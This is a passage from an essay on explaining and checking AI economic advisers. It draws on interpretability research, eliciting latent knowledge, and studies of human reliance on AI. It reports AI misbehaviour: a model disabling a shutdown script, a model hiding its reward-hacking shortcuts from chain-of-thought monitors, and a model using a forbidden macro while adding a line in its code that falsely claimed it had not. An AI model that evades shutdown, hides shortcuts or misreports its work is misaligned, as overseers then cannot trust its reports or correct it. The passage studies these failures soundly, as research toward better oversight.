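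Given the right starting row, some of these automata can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Wolfram argues that no general shortcut for them can exist, because a shortcut would itself have to run on a computer, and no computer can reach the result of every possible computation, including its own, faster than the computation itself does.

That argument covers systems that can act as general-purpose computers. Wolfram proposes, but does not prove, that irreducibility is common in nature. *The Relevance of Computation Irreducibility as Computation Universality in Economics* (Velupillai, 2013) applies the idea to economics. But even if someone could in principle arrange an economy to perform any calculation, ordinary recessions might not be that intricate. Wolfram similarly concedes that the known ways of building computers out of physical systems are "arcane", and that irreducibility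 would be rare in physics if it occurred only in such computers.

An irreducible system is hard to predict, but its mechanism can still be easy to state. The rule of a cellular automaton fully describes how it works and fits on one line. Wolfram also accepts that some questions about an irreducible system may have simpler answers. A board needs to know only whether inflation will be nearer 2 per cent or 5, not which shops will close in March.

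In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram is more pessimistic and suggests that many systems have only a small, superficial amount of regularity to find. Economies seem to have more than that, at least over short periods. The Czech National Bank's random forest estimates the current quarter's growth to within about 0.2 percentage points from a few dozen indicators. More generally, an adviser does far less computation than the millions of people whose behaviour it forecasts. If it regularly forecasts some aspect of the economy well, there is a shortcut for predicting that aspect, although people may not be able to understand it.

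### Simulations that nobody can follow

Philosophers of science have a related worry about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything relevant to justifying its result. The process is essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of it. Most simulations are essentially opaque to people because nobody could check billions of steps in a lifetime.

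Humphreys gives the example of agent-based simulations, in which large-scale patterns often appear only when someone runs the simulation, and researchers may need new concepts to describe them. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that with a good enough computer you could record the movement of every molecule in a glass of water, but you would have only "a mountain of computer tape" in which to look for turbulence or temperature.

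Yet people understood a good deal about temperature before anyone could simulate a molecule. Weinberg's example shows that a complete record isn't an explanation, but an explanation may still exist. Humphreys' definition also leaves room for judgement about which steps matter. One mathematician may consider a step in a proof essential, while another may find it too trivial to mention. Operators who want to predict an adviser and catch its errors may not need to know most of the steps.

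Humphreys defines opacity by what a particular person can know. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021), Alvarado argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from a person's limits, so more skilled people wouldn't remove it.

Climate models are a practical test, because scientists wrote their code and know the physics behind it. Lenhard and Winsberg argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010) that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to work out how much each part of a complex climate model contributes to its successes and failures. The parts interact continuously while the model runs. Programmers also add quick fixes suited to the model at the time, and later parts depend on those fixes. When a model goes wrong, the fault may therefore not lie in any one part.

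O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that scientists regularly trace errors to their sources. At the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, scientists supplied a climate model with new emissions data, and the surface temperatures it gave were too high. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and found that the main cause was the part that simulates clouds, which form around particles in the air.

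Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that this doesn't show how much of the error the clouds alone caused. That is true, but the question may have no single answer when parts interact. Suppose a model is 2 degrees too warm, and correcting either the clouds or the particles would fix it completely. It makes little sense to ask what percentage of the error each caused, and the scientists don't need that percentage to repair the model.

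An economic authority could diagnose its own model in the same way, as the European Central Bank did after the inflation surge. However, the climate scientists already knew the temperatures were too high when they looked for a cause. The method helps operators find the source of a known error, which is easier than noticing an error in a forecast of something that hasn't happened yet.

### Must a shorter explanation be wrong somewhere?

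Rudin's point that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong has a mathematical counterpart. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures the complexity of a model *f* by *K*(*f*), the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs. If an explanation *g* is simpler than the model by more than a fixed amount *c*, the two must disagree on at least one input:

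$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for some } x.$$

The proof is short. If the explanation and the model agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the shortest program for the model could not be longer than the explanation's.

This claim is nearly true by definition, and it sets no minimum on how often the explanation is wrong. An adviser might follow a one-line rule except when given one bizarre combination of inputs that never occurs. The rule would be an imperfect explanation of the adviser, but the error wouldn't matter to a board using it.

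The errors are much larger if the model's answers have no pattern. Rao considers a model that gives a random yes or no to each possible input. Rao's calculation supports the conclusion that any explanation shorter than about 18 per cent of the full table of answers must be wrong at least a quarter of the time. Rao goes too far in concluding the same about any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, because someone could copy nine-tenths of it, guess the rest and be wrong only about a twentieth of the time. In any case, an adviser whose answers were random would be useless.

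Rao also estimates how long an explanation might need to be when a model's output changes smoothly with its inputs. One simple method divides each input into ten ranges and lists the output for every combination. Two inputs require 100 entries, but the 122 indicators in Deep-π*, the European Central Bank's model of trend inflation, would require 10¹²² entries. Such a list would work for any sufficiently smooth model, but many models don't need one. If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, the list needs just one entry for each range of the sum, just as total income was enough when every household spent the same share.

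Even a short program may not be intelligible. The rules of Wolfram's cellular automata are very simple by Rao's measure, yet people can't foresee what some of these automata will do. Rao's results limit how short an accurate explanation can be, but they don't show whether people will understand it.

They also allow for explanations that cover only part of a model's behaviour. Rao shows that an explanation that only has to work near current conditions can be at least as accurate as an equally complex one that has to work everywhere. For example, an adviser's growth forecast might fall by 0.1 points for each quarter-point rise in interest rates, up to a rise of one point, then collapse because banks start to fail. The 0.1-point rule is a good explanation for a board considering an ordinary rate rise, but not for one considering a rise of three points.

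Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error together. But Rao's definition requires an explanation to give an output for every input. An explanation that is allowed to omit some cases can be both short and correct wherever it applies. The adviser's staff could tell the board that each quarter point subtracts 0.1 for rises of up to one point, and that they have no short explanation beyond that. The board would then know when it was relying on a forecast that nobody could explain, provided the staff had set that limit correctly.

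## Can an explanation be checked when nobody knows the right answer?

An explanation that covers only ordinary conditions can still help a board, but only if it is true, and a false one may sound just as convincing. Suppose an adviser recommends an emergency loan to a bank and explains that the bank is solvent but short of cash. The bank's survival or failure won't show whether the explanation was right, and the board can't rerun the crisis to find out. An insolvent bank can survive with the loan and some luck, and a solvent one can fail if its depositors panic.

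### An adviser that reports what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and the AI carries out the series whose forecast video looks best to people. Some action series might let a thief tamper with the camera or leave a fake diamond behind. The video would still look fine, even though the predictor must have encoded the trick in some form to forecast the video correctly.

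One remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would answer all of those correctly. One, a "direct translator", converts what the predictor has encoded into human terms. The other, a "human simulator", predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two disagree only when the video would fool people, and nobody can label those cases for training.

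An economic adviser could have the same fault. Suppose it forecasts the figures that banks will publish, and the staff train a reporter on 500 cases in which supervisors were sure from a bank's accounts whether it was solvent. Then a bank hides losses that have made it insolvent. The adviser may have encoded the losses, because they affect how the bank behaves. A direct translator would report that the bank is insolvent, but a human simulator would report that it is sound, because a supervisor would conclude that from the accounts. The board would then mistake its own staff's opinion for independent confirmation.

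Mistakes in the training answers make this worse. If the supervisors were wrong about 10 of the 500 banks, the direct translator would agree with them 98 per cent of the time, while a human simulator that copied their mistakes would agree every time, so training would favour the human simulator. The staff could add cases in which investigators later found hidden losses, but the reporter might then learn to imitate an investigator, and it would still miss any losses that investigators can't find.

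This is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case. They think it plausible that a reporter would most naturally learn direct translation, but they want a training method that can't fail in this way. Later proposals had problems too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state, which a human simulator ignores. But a reporter could earn that reward by using the state only as a source of random numbers. If, judging by the accounts, a bank had a 70 per cent chance of being sound, the reporter could answer "sound" 70 per cent of the time, using an irrelevant number in the activations to choose when.

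### How often verbal decoders are wrong

Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, avoid part of this problem because people don't have to supply the right answers. Training rewards a description if a second network can rebuild the activation from it. This leaves open whether a description has to be true to be rewarded.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against the text that the original model had been reading, which anyone can inspect. False claims were common, and their rate barely changed during training. General claims were right more often than specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later experiment by other researchers, found that the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 were right 64 per cent of the time about a text's theme, 28 per cent about the people or things in it, and 24 per cent about details. One description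 of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

The later experiment tested how much the reward depends on the explanations being true. Before the main training, the researchers normally train both networks on another model's guesses about what the original model would be processing. This time they asked for false guesses and trained a pair of networks on those. After the main training, this pair explained 68 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 70 per cent for a normal pair, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Even the normal pair's share of plausible claims fell during training, from 21 to 7.6 per cent.

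These figures come from a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters, and another AI graded the claims. The researchers suspect that a few true fragments account for most of the explained variance. The false guesses nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a pair trained only on the paragraph about the last word explained 67 per cent of the variance.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested the claims one at a time by replacing each with a false alternative and rebuilding the activation. Only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference when replaced. The true share is probably higher, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. But the descriptions' score seems to come from getting the gist right. Many of the specific facts weren't in the activation, so the network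 that wrote the descriptions was filling them in.

For an economic adviser, this means that a description such as "worried about bank funding, as in the 2011 run on Dexia" might deserve some trust about bank funding but very little about Dexia, which is unfortunately the detail that would make it persuasive.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description could get a perfect reconstruction score and still be wrong about what the activation does. The description only has to identify the activation, just as a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him without knowing what he did.

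For example, an activation might be described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as showing the model's decision to soften bad news. The second network may need only the first part of that description to rebuild the activation. If so, it could rebuild the activation equally well from a description that gave a false purpose.

The developers don't treat the score as proof, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise confirming anything important by other means. They did this when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found them.

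Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where people need it least. Researchers could look up the faulty training data, but they can't look up whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get around this problem by making test scenarios more realistic and adding or subtracting a direction associated with being tested. Mentions of testing in the descriptions generally rose or fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference, but it might be responding to the artificial style of the prompts rather than reflecting a belief about being tested.

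A central bank would have the same difficulty. If an adviser's descriptions mentioned a coming panic more often when the staff gave it worse data, that would show that something in the adviser responds to bad data, but not that the adviser had encoded how a panic works.

One proposed fix is to also reward descriptions for accuracy. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that adding a fact-checking reward made one model's descriptions more truthful without losing the information needed to rebuild the activation. But the reward only checks for exact matches in the text, so it can't correct a false claim about what the model is doing with the text.

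### Confident answers and blind spots

Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, have a different weakness. Their stated confidence doesn't help a person decide whether to believe an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on models that had learned a secret word but never wrote it. The oracles named the right word between 17 and 65 per cent of the time. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they gave ratings that were no use for telling right answers from wrong ones. For one model hiding the word "blue", an oracle gave a right answer and a wrong one, both with 100 per cent confidence.

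Asking the same question twenty times worked better. In that example, the right answer came up in 75 per cent of the repeats and the wrong one in 10 per cent. Scoring a fixed list of 20 possible words worked best, and more than doubled one oracle's accuracy. A central bank could do this for questions with known options, such as whether an adviser expects interest rates to rise, fall or stay put, but it couldn't list the possible causes of the next crisis.

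Repetition can't reveal something that an oracle never reports. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle did much worse when it was trained on the model it would later examine, though they had expected it to do better. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on models that hid a different word did so 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on a model that hid the same word did so 35 per cent of the time. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but didn't report it. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret.

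The result comes from a single small model and a word game, but it suggests a problem for anyone who plans to build an oracle for one particular adviser. The hidden word was present throughout the oracle's training, so the oracle may have learned to treat it as background. An oracle built for one adviser might miss that adviser's most constant assumptions in the same way. For example, if the adviser always assumed that governments rescue large banks, the custom-built oracle might be the tool least likely to reveal it.

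### The reasons an AI writes for itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is easier to read than activations, and sometimes it is enough, as when Google DeepMind's researchers used it to learn why Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a shutdown script. But training usually rewards the answer rather than an accurate account of how the model reached it. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which the answer often stayed the same after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. In other experiments they cite, researchers added a misleading hint to the question, and the model followed the hint without mentioning it.

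Training can also make a model's written reasoning less honest. In October 2026 Google described a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to get a high score without properly doing the task. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

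If shortcuts rose in line with those signs, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have thought it was improving. This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

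Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning). Redwood adds that Anthropic's assessment of its models' risks doesn't depend much on being able to monitor their reasoning.

A central bank could do the same thing with good intentions if its staff rated an adviser's explanations and trained the adviser to produce more of the ones they liked. If they marked down explanations that relied on crude rules of thumb, the adviser might stop using those rules, or it might keep using them but give more respectable reasons. The explanations would look better in both cases, so the staff couldn't tell from them which had happened.

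Tools that read activations can sometimes expose the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to do a task without using macros (small stored programs). It used one anyway and added a line to its code to claim that it hadn't. It gave no reason in its written output, but descriptions of its activations referred to misleading whoever was grading the work. Those descriptions can be wrong too, but in this case anyone could check the main point by looking for the macro.

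People also give sincere reasons that can't be the real ones. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong because they had a separate record of the choice. A central bank can record everything its AI adviser computes, though it has no such record of an economist's thinking.

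### What attribution cannot guarantee

People often use Shapley values to judge how a model would respond if an input changed, but the formula doesn't measure that. The values can therefore mislead people, even though they are calculated and can't be made up the way a verbal explanation can.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the usual reading can fail badly. Their result covers every method with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the inputs' shares add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output over some comparison data:

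$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The second property is linearity, which means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's share must depend only on its own effect. Shapley values calculated with SHAP have both properties.

A simple example shows why this causes trouble. Two advisers forecast growth from the interest rate alone. The comparison data contain rates of 1, 2 and 3 per cent equally often, and today's rate is 4 per cent.

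| Interest rate | Adviser A's growth forecast | Adviser B's growth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 4% (today) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4.25% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Advisers A and B both forecast average growth of 2.0 per cent over the comparison data and 1.0 per cent today, so the interest rate gets a share of −1.0 in both. A further rise in the interest rate would lower A's forecast but raise B's. A board that read −1.0 as "higher rates reduce growth" would therefore be wrong about B, and it couldn't tell from the attribution which adviser it had.

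The theorem shows that this can happen in any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks. Someone who relies only on such attributions can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss at telling whether an output would rise or fall, or whether it would respond to an input at all. An input with a share of zero can still affect the output, but researchers designing a clinical trial had concluded that rules for admitting patients had no effect if their share was zero.

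This guarantee covers the worst case, so attributions may do better on a particular model. They work well for linear models, but Bilodeau and colleagues found that they also failed on average in simple polynomial models and in tests on eight standard datasets.

The staff can find out what an adviser would forecast at 4.25 per cent by entering that figure and running the model. They may need many runs to cover other changes, and they have to keep the combinations of inputs realistic, but they don't need to know what the economy would do.

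### Checks that don't need the right answer

The same idea works for any explanation that makes predictions about the adviser. Suppose the explanation is that the adviser recommends a rate cut because banks are short of funding. The staff can write down what it would recommend in 100 new cases if that were true, then run the cases. They should choose cases in which a rival explanation, such as weak exports, predicts a different recommendation. If both explanations make the same correct predictions in 90 cases, only the other 10 can show which explanation is better.

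Checking an explanation of what happens inside the adviser also requires interventions. Šekrst and Geld describe an example from research on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". Researchers believed it first worked out "Texas", so they suppressed the feature for Texas and added one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

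Researchers can test verbal descriptions in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after an instruction implied that it would be rewarded for even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, worked out the matching change in the activation and applied it to the model. The model gave odd numbers more often. The edit contained no number, so it didn't simply push the model towards a particular word. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

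An explanation can also pass a test in one setting and fail it in another. In Munigety's experiments on GPT-2 small, rewording the sentences weakened the features' effects but hardly changed the effect of the most important attention head. A test in calm conditions is therefore weak evidence about what an adviser will do in a crisis. The staff should at least run the interventions on the most extreme data they have.

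If researchers get their explanation from a simplified copy of the model, as they did in the Dallas case, it may not describe how the original works. Olah (2025) warns in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that the copy may produce the same outputs by a different method, just as different algorithms can sort the same list. Testing the original model, as the Dallas researchers did, reduces this risk.

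Agreement between methods helps if one can fail without the other. Dingeto trained two networks together on artificial text, one to describe activations and the other to rebuild them from the descriptions. In all five standard runs, the pair developed a private code. For instance, such a pair might always write "the seller is angry" when the price is high, whatever the seller's mood. The second network would rebuild the activation correctly, but a human reader would learn something false. A rebuilding network trained separately exposed the codes because it couldn't use them.

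By the same logic, asking an oracle twenty times only tests whether one method gives consistent answers. Comparing its answers with a probe's is a better check where there are enough labelled examples to train the probe, since a probe found hidden words that Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles left out.

Dingeto proposes preparing for this during training, by using simple probes to read chosen facts from the model's activations and rewarding the model for keeping those facts readable. Dingeto tested the method on a small language model, with an adversary writing false explanations designed to get a high reconstruction score. A fresh probe ranked true claims above false ones 95 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent, or roughly chance, for a model without the special training. A central bank could ask for an adviser whose estimates of unemployment and bank funding stayed readable. It would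 have to choose those quantities in advance, so the method would not help detect a danger that nobody had thought to include.

### A simulated economy with known rules

None of these checks can fully distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Doing that requires cases where people are fooled but somebody still knows the truth, which researchers can create in a simulated economy.

In one version, the researchers could train a network to forecast inflation from runs generated with the simple Phillips curve from earlier, in which inflation matches expectations when unemployment is 5 per cent. In most runs, people expect 2 per cent inflation throughout. In a few, the government has held unemployment slightly below 5 per cent, and people have come to expect the previous year's inflation. The network might learn the full rule, including how expectations change, or only the pattern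 that holds while people expect 2 per cent.

Next, a different team that doesn't know the rules decodes the network and writes down which of the two the network has learned. The simulated government changes its policy only after this answer is recorded, and then holds unemployment at 3 per cent. As in the earlier example, inflation rises each year and reaches 5 per cent in the third.

| What the network learned | Its forecast for the third year | If the team reported the full rule | If the team reported the old pattern |
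|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 5% | Explanation correct | Explanation wrong |
| The old pattern | 3% | Explanation wrong | Explanation correct |

The test distinguishes a network's mistakes about the economy from a team's mistakes about the network. A network that forecasts 3 per cent is wrong about the economy, but a team that predicted this forecast has understood the network. A board needs the team to have that understanding so that the team can warn it before the policy changes. A real network could also learn a partly correct account of the economy, and the team would then have to predict how far the network's forecasts would fall short.

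To test whether a reporter is a human simulator, researchers could add banks that hide losses from their published accounts, and simulated supervisors who see only those accounts. They would train the reporter on the honest banks. Before asking it about the dishonest ones, they would use the true losses to fit a probe, because the reporter can't reveal losses that the network never encoded. If the probe found the losses but the reporter still called the banks sound, the reporter would be repeating what a supervisor would believe.

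Dingeto's artificial text included a very simple marketplace with known facts. Probes could recover some of these facts from the activations 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but the descriptions stated them correctly only 15 to 26 per cent of the time. Nobody could have measured so exactly how much the descriptions left out on ordinary text, where the right answers aren't known. However, the marketplace had no policy change, and its sentences came from a fixed template.

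The designers of a simulated economy could start with one equation and add households, banks and expectations until the decoding team began to fail. That would give a central bank a rough idea of how complex an adviser's task can be before its explanations stop being reliable. Using several economies with different rules would help, because a team that has seen a Phillips curve in one economy will look for one in the next.

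## Do explanations help the people who must act on the advice?

Suppose a decoding team succeeds, and a central bank's board gets a true account of why its adviser forecasts a contraction. The account is useful only if it helps the board make better decisions. Studies have often found that explanations bring little or no such benefit, though people who demand them usually assume they help. Most of these studies tested ordinary people making small decisions.

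### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In an early series of experiments, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices, most of them with the help of a formula. The formula gave each feature a fixed weight, such as $350,000 for every bathroom, so the weights were clearly a faithful explanation of its predictions. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The formula had two features for some people and eight for others, but the two versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment. Any difference in people's estimates therefore came from how much of the model they could see.

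The participants guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed best, so they passed the first half of the intelligibility test, which is to predict the adviser's output in a new case.

People must also spot when the output is wrong, and seeing the formula made them worse at this. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula predicted far too high a price because it did not account for this odd combination. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the error was on their screen. For a similar apartment with two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people who had one.

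The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

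The model is primitive by current standards, but that matters little because the experiments tested how people use an explanation rather than how well a model predicts. A bigger limitation is that the participants were laypeople recruited online. An economist who has worked with a model for ten years may read its equations differently.

### Following the advice more, right or wrong

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, whose participants included doctors, students and online workers. On average, people with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher (Hedges' *g*) than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 points, the second difference would be about 2 points.

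Explanations made no significant difference. The loss was 0.25 in experiments with explanations and 0.21 in those without. This is weaker evidence than the apartment experiments, because it compares different studies and combines good explanations with bad ones. Most of the AI systems were also much less capable than today's.

People's own skill at the task mattered much more. In one study, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55 per cent of the reviews correctly on their own and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. With the birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust an AI's answer.

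More recent experiments have mostly found that explanations change people's confidence or behaviour more than their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation. The explanation still made them more confident. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no significant change in accuracy over about 6,400 decisions, but people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when it gave only a prediction.

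*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

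An explanation can improve people's decisions on average without making them any better at catching the adviser's errors. Suppose it makes them 10 percentage points more likely to follow the adviser on yes-or-no questions, whether or not the adviser is right. If the adviser is right on 80 questions out of 100, they gain 8 correct decisions and lose 2. If the economy changes and the adviser is right on only 30, they gain 3 and lose 7. Researchers who tested the explanation only in stable conditions would therefore recommend it, even though it would do harm in a crisis.

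This could also account for an encouraging result in a newer review. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with an AI again did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI explained itself. The gain was also larger when the AI was better at the task than the people were, and in those cases anything that made people follow it more would help. Newer models may also give better explanations. The researchers treat the finding as exploratory because the studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

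### Experts, and people who would rather not know

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Experts seem more prone to under-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices at judging whether tutors had responded correctly to students. The AI alone was right 80 per cent of the time, and people using it did worse than that in most conditions. The novices followed the AI more, which made them more accurate overall than the experienced tutors, but they also accepted more of its mistakes. The experienced tutors sometimes rejected its correct suggestions.

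*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance across many kinds of system. If that holds for central banks, a board of economists may at first ignore good advice, long before the advice starts to become the decision. These economists would need an explanation of what the adviser has detected that they have missed. An explanation for a newcomer should instead point out the adviser's weaknesses.

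Some people avoid explanations. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as lenders who could see an AI's predictions of default. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less often when Chan hid the borrowers' demographics.

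A central bank might have a similar motive. If an adviser forecast low inflation because it expected unemployment to rise sharply, a board that knew this would have to defend it in public. In a second experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when these added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. So we can't judge how useful explanations are from how often operators ask for them.

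### Teaching chess champions what AlphaZero had learned

The best evidence that people can learn from an AI's internal representation comes from chess. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program, learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

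They started from positions in which AlphaZero clearly preferred one sequence of moves to another. They recorded its activations along the preferred sequence, *z*⁺, and along the inferior one, *z*⁻, and looked for a direction *v* that separated the two at every step *t*:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}.$$

Suppose the activations at one step are (2, 1, 3) for the preferred sequence and (2, 4, 1) for the inferior one. The direction (0, 0, 1) gives 3 for the preferred sequence and 1 for the inferior one, so it might stand for something AlphaZero's plan was meant to achieve. The method favours directions with few non-zero numbers, which keeps out irrelevant information.

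To test each candidate, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that didn't know the concept, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to people, so they compared how well each one could be rebuilt from activations on AlphaZero's games and on human games. They dropped 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates because the rebuilding wasn't consistently better with AlphaZero's games. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

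The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

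In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness near the opposing king so that it could later give up its queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmaster chose a more natural move that developed a piece. Before the lesson, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept, including this one, but solved two of four new ones afterward.

The study had only four players, so Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. No comparison group of grandmasters practised on other puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players who constantly look for unusual ideas.

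Even so, the experiment offers a way to teach concepts that people have no word for, which probes and verbal descriptions can't easily convey. The researchers had trouble describing what the concepts meant, but the grandmasters could apparently learn some of them from examples.

### Practice positions for economists

A central bank could try to teach its economists in the same way, but it would have too few examples. Each grandmaster studied at least 12 solved puzzles. An average OECD country has one financial crisis every 43 years, so 12 crises would take more than 500 years.

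The scoring is a bigger problem. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero is much stronger than the grandmasters. Nobody has shown that an AI economic adviser is that much better than a central bank's staff. Economists who learned to agree with it would also learn its mistakes, and doing so would raise their scores. A grandmaster can also play through a surprising line and see why it works, but a central bank's board can't try out a bank rescue to see what happens.

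Economists would therefore need practice on cases where the adviser was wrong. A bank could use past quarters for practice on routine forecasts. For each quarter, the economists would see the data available at the time, predict the adviser's forecast and the size of its error, and then see the forecast and the outcome. Forty years of data would provide 160 exercises, though the bank might have to disguise the dates because economists remember 2008. Past quarters include too few crises, so the bank could add some from a simulated economy, but the economists might then learn how the simulation behaves instead of how the real economy does.

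### What weather forecasters ask for

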